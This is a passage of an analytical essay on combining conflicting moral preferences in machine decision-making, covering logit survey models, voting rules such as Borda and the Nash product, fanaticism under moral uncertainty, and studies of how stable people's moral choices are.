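The two systems rank the 16 policies from the survey in the same order, but any two classes disagree about 28 to 33 of the 120 possible pairs of policies.

Martinho and colleagues compared the systems on 5,000 random pairs of policies. Each feature could take any value between the extremes used in the survey, so a policy might cut the vehicle tax by €150 instead of €300. The systems chose different policies in 85 pairs, or 1.7 per cent. In the three of these cases that the team describes, the one-class system chose a policy that saved time, while the three-class system chose a generally safer one that was slower or more expensive.

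Martinho and colleagues acknowledge that 85 is not a large number, but they take it as a sign that moral uncertainty matters. They also ask which machine should prevail when the two disagree. They generally favour the three-class system because it has a basis in philosophical theory, is practical to run, and fits the survey answers better even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

The last of these reasons doesn't apply to the machine's decisions. The three-class model explains the answers better because it keeps the groups apart, but the machine's score merges them into a single set of weights. That set cannot fit the answers better than the one-class weights, which are by definition the best-fitting single set. *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022), the dissertation that includes this study, calls the one-class model "an improper benchmark"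 that helps readers interpret the other model's values.

### Three sets of weights become one

The systems agree so often because of how linear functions average. Let β_mt be the weight that class t gives to feature x_m. (The model also has a constant for each class, but it is the same for every policy and cannot affect a ranking.) The share-weighted average is

V = Σ_t P(t) × Σ_m β_mt × x_m = Σ_m (Σ_t P(t) × β_mt) × x_m

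The expression in brackets is the average weight of feature m. We can therefore calculate the four average weights once, discard the classes, and get the same ranking of any set of policies. For vehicle tax, the average is 0.138 × (−2.56) + 0.646 × (−0.97) + 0.215 × (−1.02) = −1.20. The same calculation with the published estimates gives the other three averages.

| | One-class weights | Average of the three classes | Ratio |
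|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tax (€300 a year) | −0.98 | −1.20 | 1.23 |
| Travel time (20 minutes a day) | −0.52 | −0.60 | 1.15 |
| Serious injuries (100 a year) | −1.11 | −1.43 | 1.29 |
| Deaths (5 a year) | −0.79 | −1.07 | 1.35 |

So the "uncertain" machine ranks policies exactly as a machine that was certain of the weights in the middle column would. No one could tell from its choices between policies that the weights came from three groups. The test measured only how much two sets of fixed weights differ.

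The two sets of weights differ very little. If all four ratios between them were equal, the systems would never disagree, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves a ranking unchanged. The actual ratios run from 1.15 to 1.35, with the higher ones for safety, which explains why the three-class system favoured safer policies. The angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors in four dimensions, is about 2.5 degrees. If the differences between random policies pointed equally in all directions, two linear systems would disagree about a share of pairs equal to their angle divided by 180 degrees. That predicts disagreement on 1.4 per cent of pairs, or about 70 in 5,000. The systems disagreed on 85, which is slightly higher, but chance could account for the difference.

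The two systems also disagree only on near ties. In Martinho and colleagues' plot of the 85 cases, the two policies differ by no more than about 0.15 under either system, while the one-class values of the 16 original policies span 6.8. Any two of those 16 differ by at least 0.26 on the one-class scale, which is why their order did not change.

Sampling error probably affects the machine more than the number of classes does. The standard errors of the one-class weights are about 0.07, which corresponds to a typical change in direction of about 4 degrees if we ignore any correlation between the errors. Surveying a different set of 99 commuters would therefore probably change more of the machine's decisions than going from one class to three did.

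An example shows how averaging treats a disagreement between groups. Suppose two policies differ only in that policy A saves every car commuter 13.2 more minutes per working day than policy B but leads to two more deaths a year. In the survey's units, these differences are 0.66 of a time step and 0.4 of a deaths step.

| | Value of the time saved | Value of the extra deaths | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
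| One-class system | 0.343 | −0.317 | +0.026 |
| Three-class system | 0.395 | −0.426 | −0.031 |
| Financially-driven (14%) | 0.079 | −0.224 | −0.146 |
| Want-it-alls (65%) | 0.216 | −0.564 | −0.348 |
| Efficient (22%) | 1.135 | −0.144 | +0.991 |

The one-class system picks A and the three-class system picks B. Avoiding one death a year is worth about 6.1 minutes of every commuter's day in the first system and about 7.1 in the second. Both systems rate A and B almost equally, although each of the three classes clearly prefers one of them. The efficient class's strong preference for A nearly cancels the other two classes' preference for B.

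### Counting answers or adding up values

The one-class weights are not the average of the class weights, even though both come from the same answers. A logit model fitted to a mixed population depends on how many people chose each option, and strong convictions have only a limited effect on that number. Suppose 70 per cent of people value policy A 1 unit more than policy B, and 30 per cent value B 3 units more than A. By the logit formula, 73 per cent of the larger group and 5 per cent of the smaller group choose A, or 53 per cent overall. A one-class model then puts A ahead by 0.10, but the average value puts B ahead by 0.2, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

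Researchers who train language models on human preferences face the same problem, because they too usually fit one logit model to many people's choices. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), this procedure treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, even with unlimited data, such a model converges to the Borda ranking, which orders options by how often they win against the others, instead of the ranking by average value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that calling this procedure estimation hides a choice of aggregation rule and its moral trade-offs.

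The one-class machine in the Dutch comparison also combines conflicting views, using a rule that nobody chose deliberately. That rule has a serious defect, because it can rank two options in the wrong order even when everyone agrees about them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this result, which Ge and colleagues found in 2024 for a single model fitted to mixed preferences.

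The Dutch estimates allow such a case too. Suppose policy A, compared with policy B, costs each car owner €48 less a year, adds 3.8 minutes to the working day, and results in 68 fewer serious injuries and five more deaths a year. All three classes prefer B, but the one-class system picks A. None of the margins is above 0.04, and all are well within the error of the estimates. Still, averaging the classes by share rules out this mistake, because if every class rates B higher, B's average is higher too. This is a better argument for the three-class system than its fit to the data.

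### Consistent answers count for more

The average has a defect of its own. As we saw, logit estimates measure value relative to noise. Let α_t be the weights of class t on some common scale, and let c_t be the consistency of its answers, which is high when there is little noise. The analyst does not observe α_t. She estimates β_t = c_t × α_t, and the machine's weights become

Σ_t P(t) × β_t = Σ_t P(t) × c_t × α_t

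A group's influence therefore depends on its share multiplied by its consistency. Suppose a safer road policy is worth 1 to one group and −1 to another group of equal size. If the second group's answers are half as noisy, its estimate is −2. The average is then −0.5, and the machine rejects the policy even though the two groups are equally large and feel equally strongly.

Choice modellers call this property scale. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define differences in scale as differences in how strongly factors outside the model affect people's choices, relative to the factors in it. Carelessness is only one possible cause of these differences. A respondent who thinks hard about what each road policy would do to cyclists or the climate will give answers that appear random in a model with four features. Her estimated weights will be small, and she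 will have less influence on the machine because the survey left out what she cares about.

Nobody can correct this from the choices alone, because they don't separate differences in people's weights from differences in how randomly people choose. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) was an influential attempt to separate the two. It discusses the argument that people differ in their weights largely because some choose more randomly than others, and it adds a term for scale to the usual model. Hess and Train reply that such a term picks up anything that makes all of a person's weights large or small together, including strong feelings about every feature. Latent class models have the same limitation. They allow the classes to differ in scale but cannot show how much of the difference between classes is due to scale.

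The effect is visible in the Dutch data. When Chorus and colleagues let the general inclination to oppose policies vary from person to person, all four weights rose by 10 to 12 per cent. The respondents and their answers were the same, but the model now explained some of what it had treated as noise, so every weight grew relative to the remaining noise. The averaged class weights are probably larger than the one-class weights for much the same reason. A uniform increase across classes is harmless, but an increase in one class alone gives that class more influence. If the efficient class's weights were 15 per cent larger, the three-class system would switch to policy A in the example above and accept the two extra deaths.

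Ratios within a class are free of noise, so a designer could convert each class's values into money before averaging. In the three-class system's own units, five fewer deaths a year are worth €267 of annual vehicle tax. Averaging the three classes' own amounts instead gives about €315. For 100 fewer serious injuries, the value rises from €358 to €435. This change of unit rotates the machine's weights by about 4.6 degrees, nearly twice the angle between the one-class and three-class systems. It also requires a new moral assumption, that €300 matters equally to everyone. The financially-driven class loses most from the change, because its members' strong dislike of the tax now counts as a low valuation of everything else.

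This is the same problem philosophers face in comparing stakes across theories. The survey's numbers don't solve it, because each class's numbers are in units of that class's own noise. Martinho and colleagues write that MacAskill and Bogosian's framework overcomes the incomparability of moral theories by treating moral uncertainty as a vote among them. Their own formula adds up values instead of counting votes, so it lacks that advantage.

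People with firm convictions probably answer more consistently, so consistency may carry some moral information. But the analyst would need evidence other than the choices to tell firm convictions from careful answering. Echenique and colleagues propose using response time. They model a decision as a process in which evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The process tends to be faster when the difference in value is larger, so quick answers indicate strong preferences. They prove that an analyst can use choices and response times together to recover a population's average value, even if each person answers only one question.

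The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which the paper describes as equivalent to assuming a common level of noise. A cautious person who waits for more evidence has a wider boundary, so she answers more slowly and more consistently than a less cautious person with the same values. Under this method, her caution would look like weak preferences. The paper discusses possible adjustments, but in its main results, comparing people still depends on an assumption about noise.

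### When the classes have to stay apart

More complicated value functions do not by themselves make a machine morally uncertain. Any average of value functions is itself a single value function, so a machine that maximises it acts on one view. For example, if a fifth of the population had a taboo penalty of 2 and nobody else had one, the machine would apply a penalty of 0.4 to every taboo trade, which would only slightly discourage trades that some people consider forbidden.

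With non-linear values, though, the average may be a view that no single class could hold. Suppose half the population objects strongly once a policy causes more than two extra deaths a year, and the other half only once it causes more than four. The average then has two steps, one at two deaths and one at four, which a one-class model with a single threshold could not reproduce. Calculating the right average therefore requires the classes, although the machine can discard them afterwards.

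The classes still matter after the calculation if the machine combines them in some way other than averaging. One of the survey policies reduced taxes, travel time and deaths but caused 100 more serious injuries a year. Only 46 per cent of respondents supported it, but both systems would adopt it if they could also choose to keep things as they were, as the respondents could. Its advantage over the status quo is 3.55 for the financially-driven, −0.74 for the want-it-alls and 1.12 for the efficient, which averages to +0.26 when weighted by class share. The financially-driven, the smallest class, contribute 0.49 to that average, which outweighs the −0.47 from the want-it-alls, the largest. If each class instead cast a vote weighted by its share, the policy would lose by 65 to 35.

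A limit on how much any group may lose can produce yet another result. In the choice between 13.2 minutes and two deaths, both the average and a vote of the classes favour policy B. But under B, each person in the efficient class loses the equivalent of €292 a year in vehicle tax, while under A, each of the want-it-alls loses €108 and each of the financially-driven loses €17. A rule that no class may lose more than €200 per person would therefore select A. Many people would reject that outcome because two more people would die each year so that commuters could save time. Protecting minorities is therefore not always the safer policy, and the limit itself needs a moral justification.

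Finally, a machine could abstain when the classes disagree. Neither system in *Computer Says I Don't Know* ever does so. The three classes agree about 74 of the 120 pairs of survey policies and disagree about the other 46, but the averaged score ranks all 120 in the same way and doesn't show which are contested. Abstaining in all 46 cases would probably be too cautious, because even the smallest class could then block a decision over a slight preference. A more selective rule would have to distinguish slight disagreements from serious ones, which would again require the designer to compare the strength of different groups' preferences.

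## Other rules for combining conflicting moral views

A designer who keeps the groups separate must still combine their verdicts into one decision, and a plain weighted average is only one way to do so. Suppose a town can afford only one of three road policies: cutting the vehicle tax, rebuilding junctions (which shortens journeys and prevents a few crashes), or putting up crash barriers (which prevents many more crashes). The townspeople hold three views, and the invented scores below show how good each policy is according to each view.

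| View | Share | Tax cut | Junctions | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money first | 45% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Time first | 35% | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Safety first | 20% | 1 | 6 | 60 |

If the town follows the largest view, it cuts the tax. If it uses the weighted average, it chooses the barriers, because 20 per cent of 60 is more than any other policy's total score.

The Borda count, a voting rule from eighteenth-century France, uses only the order of the scores, not their size. Under each view, the top policy gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. We weight these points by the view's share.

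Another rule equalises the variance of each view's scores before averaging them. For each view, we subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. All views then have the same spread, so a view no longer gets extra influence just because its scores are large.

The Nash product multiplies scores instead of adding them, with each view's share as an exponent:

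N(a) = Π_t W_t(a)^C(t)

Multiplying the scores is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. A very low score from any sizeable view pulls the product down, so the rule favours policies that offer something to everyone.

| Rule | Tax cut | Junctions | Barriers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest view decides | 10 | 2 | 1 | Tax cut |
| Weighted average | 5.05 | 5.25 | 13.15 | Barriers |
| Borda count | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.75 | Junctions |
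| Average after equalising variance | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.29 | Tax cut |
| Nash product | 2.82 | 4.22 | 2.89 | Junctions |

Every policy wins under at least one rule. The rules differ mainly in how they treat one view's score of 60, which may reflect real stakes or only an arbitrary choice of units. Dividing all three of that view's scores by 10 would make the tax cut win under averaging but would not change the winner under any other rule in the table.

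A different weakness of the Nash product is that it needs a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to each of the time-first view's scores, the differences between them stay the same, but the tax cut now has the highest product. The option with the highest average would not change.

### A model of every voter

The Borda count is one of many voting rules, and Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried to make the choice among them unnecessary. They started from 18.3 million Moral Machine decisions by 1.3 million people and fitted a separate model to each person. The model describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of victims of each type and whether they are passengers or pedestrians. If x and z are the feature lists of two outcomes, the probability that voter i prefers x is

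P_i(x over z) = Φ(β_i · (x − z))

Here β_i is the voter's list of weights, the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up the results, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which works much like the logit formula.

The team then averaged the 1.3 million lists of weights into one, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult them all. In a dilemma, the average represents a whole electorate whose rankings vary randomly around it. The team proved that, in such an electorate, the outcome with the highest score on the average weights wins under the Borda count, simple plurality voting and several other common rules. The car can therefore pick that outcome without holding a vote.

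The proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because averaging has already removed the disagreement that makes voting rules differ. The voting rules give different results in the town because its people hold three distinct views. If we replaced them with noisy copies of one average person, the rules would agree there too. The important choice in this system is to average, and the vote afterwards adds little.

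The team tested the learning and averaging steps separately in simulations with ten features and five options per dilemma. The learned models produced the same winner as the voters' true weights in 84.3 per cent of cases with 30 comparisons from each simulated voter, and in 92.4 per cent with 100. Replacing the voters' true weights with their average preserved the winner of a Borda count in up to 93.9 per cent of cases. On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model produced the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

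These last figures compare the average with the fitted models, not with the people themselves. Each person had made only about 14 comparisons, which Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge may be too few. In a simulation with 20 features, close to the real number, even 30 comparisons per voter gave the right winner only 74.6 per cent of the time. The simulated voters also varied around a single centre, so the simulations could not show how averaging affects a minority with a distinct outlook.

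Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. In their model, a majority and a minority each have one set of weights, which we can picture as an arrow of fixed length. The machine follows the average of the two arrows, weighted by group size. From this geometry we can calculate how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 28 per cent of disputes if the arrows are 60 degrees apart, 26 per cent at 90 degrees and only 13 per cent at 150 degrees. Its influence falls further below its share as the disagreement deepens. Averaging is still much less harsh on the minority than a separate majority vote on each dispute, which the minority would always lose.

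The minority does worse if people answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average points exactly where the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither group gains by changing. No equilibrium exists when the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed.

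A machine could avoid the problem by drawing one person at random and applying her weights. Nobody would then have a reason to lie, and the minority would win 30 per cent of disputes on average. But this would leave momentous decisions to chance. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since no car was going to use their answers, but patients and surgeons might have a strong reason if they knew that a survey would set the priorities for allocating kidneys.

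### A Borda count that nobody chose

Fitting one logit model to everybody's pairwise choices ranks the options as a Borda count would, so designers can adopt a voting rule without noticing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the equivalence when data are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each option any value.

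In the town example, if everyone follows their own view, 55 per cent choose the junctions over the tax cut and 80 per cent choose them over the barriers, an average of 67.5 per cent. The tax cut averages 45 per cent and the barriers 37.5 per cent. These averages are half the Borda scores in the table. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values that make each option's predicted share of wins match its actual share, and an option with a larger predicted share must have a higher value. The fitted model therefore ranks the junctions first, then the tax cut, then the barriers.

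Such a model can put a majority's mild preference ahead of a minority's much stronger one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

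Borda rankings also depend on which options are on the list. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins the Borda count. If we delete u and v, option y wins, although no one has changed their mind about x and y. So a researcher who adds a few unpopular options to a survey may change which of the popular ones a machine prefers.

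Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of values for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to the designer that people disagree about that option or judged it by conflicting standards, but it does not show how to resolve the conflict.

### Trolleys on a grid

Some researchers want a rule that works even when moral theories share no scale. Besides the credence-weighted reward described earlier, Ecoffet and Lehman developed two rules based on what they call proportional say, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns to outcomes. They tested both rules in small simulated grid worlds.

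In each world, a runaway trolley is heading for X people. The machine can let it continue or step onto a switch that diverts it towards someone else. In one version, two people stand on the other track, and the machine can also push a large man in front of the trolley to stop it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only the harm the machine causes and treats pushing as much worse than diverting.

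| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Their first rule, Nash voting, gives each theory a representative, a program that learns to vote in that theory's interest. (The rule shares only the word "Nash" with the Nash product.) All the representatives start with the same budget and spend it on votes for or against actions. The machine multiplies each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total.

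This rule failed in two ways. When there is only one decision, each representative spends its whole budget on its favourite action, because it has no reason to save. The theory with the higher credence then always determines the outcome, whether the trolley threatens two people or many more. When the machine faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the representatives learned to save votes, and the stakes began to affect the result. The rule also failed to divert the trolley in the three-option version, because no theory ranks diverting first. The exception was when the representatives had trained without knowing which theory they would face, and even then it diverted the trolley only occasionally.

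Their second rule, variance voting, equalises the variance of the theories' scores and then averages them, as in the town example. With ten people on the track and equal credences, the compromise of diverting wins easily in a single decision, scoring 0.49 against −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing.

However, equalising variance within a single choice between two options would give every theory scores of +1 and −1, whatever the stakes. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging each theory's variance over all the situations the machine meets. The stakes of one decision then count relative to the theory's usual stakes. This works well in a simulation, where the designer controls which situations occur. A real machine's designer would have to decide which situations to include, and that decision would affect how much weight each theory gets.

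Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added an option that neither theory favours. The machine could trigger a "doomsday" event, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Suppose ten people are on the trolley's current track, one person is on the other, and the credence in utilitarianism is 60 per cent. Without the doomsday option, equalising variance in this one decision makes the machine divert the trolley. With it, the utilitarian scores are so spread out that the adjustment shrinks the difference between one death and ten to 0.06, while the deontological preference for doing nothing shrinks only to 0.22. The machine therefore lets the ten people die. Ecoffet and Lehman say that removing the option beforehand would fix this case, but they don't see how to extend the fix to more complicated ones.

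Ecoffet and Lehman attribute such failures to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that, except in trivial cases, no rule based on rankings can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid making one voter a dictator. Variance voting respects unanimity but can be affected by irrelevant options. They suspect, but do not prove, that the reverse is true of Nash voting. The plain average meets all three conditions, but only by assuming that the theories' numbers share a scale, which Ecoffet and Lehman doubt.

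### Tiny credence, enormous stakes

Even with a common scale, the plain average can let a theory that hardly anyone accepts determine the decision. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Zanetti's theory with a credence of 1 per cent was an example.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define the idea mathematically. They illustrate it with a firefighting robot in a burning apartment building. Someone has collapsed in the room on the right and will die without help. The room on the left is equally likely to hold four residents or nobody. The robot has time for only one room.

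| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontological | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted average | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although a theory with 99 per cent of the credence favours going left. Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and actions we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that then determine the whole ranking. They require this to be possible in every case because it is acceptable for a theory with little credence to break a tie.

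The plain average is provably fanatical at every level, however small. So is maximin, which ignores credences and picks the action whose worst score is least bad. For each action, a trimmed average leaves out the theories with the most extreme scores, up to a fraction k of the credence at each end, and it is fanatical only at levels above k. With 10 per cent trimming, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes left. The rule that picks the action with the highest credence-weighted median score is not fanatical at any level below one half.

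In the town, the junctions have the highest median, at 6, against 2 for the barriers and 1 for the tax cut. Raising the safety-first score for the barriers from 60 to 60 million would change nothing. But the median is also insensitive to large stakes that are real. If the money-first view grew to 51 per cent, each option's median would be its money-first score, however many lives the barriers could save. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise.

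The formulas cannot distinguish a fanatical theory from a small group with a lot to lose. The poorer students in the chatbot example are such a group, and a trimmed average might discard their scores as outliers. Most of us would want to protect the students and limit the influence of a fanatical theory, but that requires judging whether the large numbers are justified.

Survey-based machines are also vulnerable to fanaticism, because more consistent answers produce larger weights. If a small class never deviates from a strict rule, its estimated weights grow without limit and could dominate the average. Trimming makes more sense in that case, because the large weights come from the estimation method.

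### Credences that change with the situation

The rules so far give a theory the same credence whatever action the machine is considering. Szabo and Modgil argue that this is a mistake, because a theory can be more reliable about some actions than others. In their example of a burning hospital, the value of saving the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last. A small robot with limited time and computing power cannot predict this well, so it should give less weight to a utilitarian judgment about saving the insulin. It doesn't need such a prediction to know that the patient in the other room will die.

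They propose multiplying each credence by a factor between 0 and 1 for each action, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, and the robot's utilitarian judgment about the insulin gets a factor of 0.1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, which become 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. For the patient's room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Other circumstances can count against rules. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park deserves less weight when an ambulance needs to get in.

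This flexibility has a strange consequence in another version of the case, where the robot is unsure whether to follow act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each action, or two-level utilitarianism, which follows established rules and calculates only where it has none. The two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but it has to calculate the value of the insulin. All the robot's calculations get a factor of 0.1, and the rule gets a factor of 1.

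| Theory | Credence, insulin | Score, insulin | Credence, patient | Score, patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rate saving the insulin higher, but the robot saves the patient. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one action above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that this problem arises for the weighted average and similar rules whenever circumstances can shift the credences freely enough.

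They do not regard this as a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole. In their telling of the well-known case of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in every department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

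I think the comparison counts against them. Berkeley's overall admission rates were misleading about how departments treated women, and the departmental rates were a better guide. By the same reasoning, we should trust the verdict that holds within each theory, which is to save the insulin.

The reversal also depends on where the two-level theory's scale starts. If we subtract 3 from both of its scores, the insulin still scores higher by the same margin, but the averages become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient. With fixed credences, this shift could never change the decision. Szabo and Modgil could reply that the zero point is meaningful, but then someone has to determine it, along with the factors of 0.1. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust credences in this way or that machines should.

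The concern is still reasonable, because a robot that cannot predict how long a blockade will last should not treat its forecast as reliable. But it might do better to represent this as uncertainty about the facts, by assigning a probability to each possible length, without changing its moral credences.

### Asking people which rule to use

If researchers can measure people's moral weights, perhaps they can also measure which combination rule people prefer. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the plain sum with the Nash product. They asked American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk to advise a local health department by picking the "best compromise" from three proposals in each question. The proposals affected three groups of equal size differently, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit by a different amount for each group.

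One question offered these savings in dollars:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum and proposal three has the highest product. With groups of equal size, the exponents don't affect the ranking. Other questions were about waiting days, travel time or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart, in which the proposal with the highest sum covers the largest area, or a three-dimensional chart, in which the proposal with the highest product fills the largest box. The table shows the results for questions where the rules led to different choices, with 216 answers per row.

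| Charts | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |

Participants clearly preferred the product in every condition. Their preference was strongest with the area chart, which should have helped the sum, so the charts did not simply push people towards the rule they illustrated. Moore and colleagues also tested a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality. Whatever the size of the penalty, participants preferred the product's choice when the two rules disagreed, and they also preferred it to the proposal that was best for the worst-off group.

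This is good evidence about how people divide benefits among groups, but weaker evidence about how a machine should combine moral views. Asking participants for the "best compromise" encourages them to look for an option everyone can accept, and they might have answered differently if asked for the best policy. Participants without charts also struggled with the numbers. When one proposal was best by both the sum and the product, only 42 per cent of them chose it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Moore and colleagues do not think people multiply in their heads, so a simpler habit may explain the results.

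A saving in dollars also has a natural zero, which the Nash product requires, and is measured in the same unit for every group, which the sum requires. Moral weights estimated from choices have no natural zero or common unit.

The choice between the two rules may rarely matter in practice. When Moore and colleagues applied both to Moral Machine data, the rules gave different answers in 89 of 12,600 cases, or 0.7 per cent, and in a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, in 1,521 of 98,694, or about 1.5 per cent. But the rate depends heavily on the numbers used, and it reached 17 per cent when the team drew the benefits at random.

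A designer who adopts the Nash product because most participants preferred its choices has used a majority vote to select a rule that is meant to do better than majority voting. She could instead combine people's opinions about rules with an average or another Nash product, but she would need a reason for that choice too, and if she ran another survey to find one, she would again have to decide how to combine the answers.

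The town would have this problem immediately, because residents who can work out the results will favour a rule that selects their own policy. The money-first group will want to equalise the variances, the time-first group will want a Borda count or a Nash product, and the safety-first group will want the plain average. The town would then be split 45 to 35 to 20 over which rule to use, as it was over roads.

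Moore and colleagues' participants belonged to none of the groups they were judging, so they had no such interest. But someone still has to decide whether impartial strangers should choose the rule and how to combine their answers when they disagree. The designer eventually has to accept a rule for a reason other than its popularity, for example that it never overrides a preference everyone shares.

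## Whether choices reveal settled moral views

Researchers who combine people's moral views usually collect them in a survey that each person takes once. This works if each respondent has a fixed moral view that her choices reveal, apart from occasional slips. The logit model also assumes this, since only its noise changes from one answer to the next, while its weights stay the same. A one-off survey cannot test the assumption because it doesn't show whether a respondent would answer the same question the same way again.

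### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had about 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared every time with the patients and their features in a different order. The team analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost always repeated their answer. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Of the 52 people in the second study, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six repeated pairs.

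Neither misclicks nor haste explains why people answered the same pair differently. In the second study, people had to confirm every choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one case.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with many more people. The results cover the 404 participants who completed at least three valid sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. Sessions were about two days apart, and each contained 60 comparisons. The survey described patients by eight features, including dependents, years of life gained, time on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney.

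Six cases appeared twice in every session, two at each of three levels of difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. For example, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but the other seven features favoured B. In the next two cases, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

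The team measured consistency on these cases by response stability:

RS = (times the person chose her usual patient) / (times she saw the case)

For each case, response stability is the proportion of times a participant chose the patient she picked at least half the time, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. Someone who saw a case ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20 per cent. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent across the six cases and was clearly lower for the two easiest.

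Response stability can make people with no view appear to have one. If someone tosses a coin each time she sees a case, she will usually choose one patient more often than the other by chance. After six tosses, her average response stability is about 0.66.

Instability, the rate at which someone departs from her usual answer, is also lower than the chance that she will answer the same question differently in two surveys. If she departs from her usual answer 15 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, her two answers will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26 per cent.

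### Close calls

To find out which cases people found difficult, Keswani and colleagues used each person's answers to the other pairs to estimate how much weight that person gave each patient feature. They then used these weights to calculate how far apart the two patients in each repeated case were. People's answers were less stable when this difference was smaller. People who spread their weight over many features also gave less stable answers.

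Part of the link between stability and difficulty comes from the method. When someone answers inconsistently, the noise shrinks their estimated weights, as it did for the Dutch groups, and makes every pair look like a close call. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by first scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. In controversial cases, they still found a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in value, so the link is probably real.

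Some people who change their answers may still have settled views. A respondent who sees no difference between two patients can pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing her mind, and she might have flipped a coin if the survey had allowed it. But this doesn't help the analyst much, because active learning selects close calls, and those questions get the least dependable answers.

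### Whether the weights change too

People could waver on a few close calls while their weights stayed the same. To check, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logit model to each person's answers in each session. They had each pair of models predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and defined model stability as

MS = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

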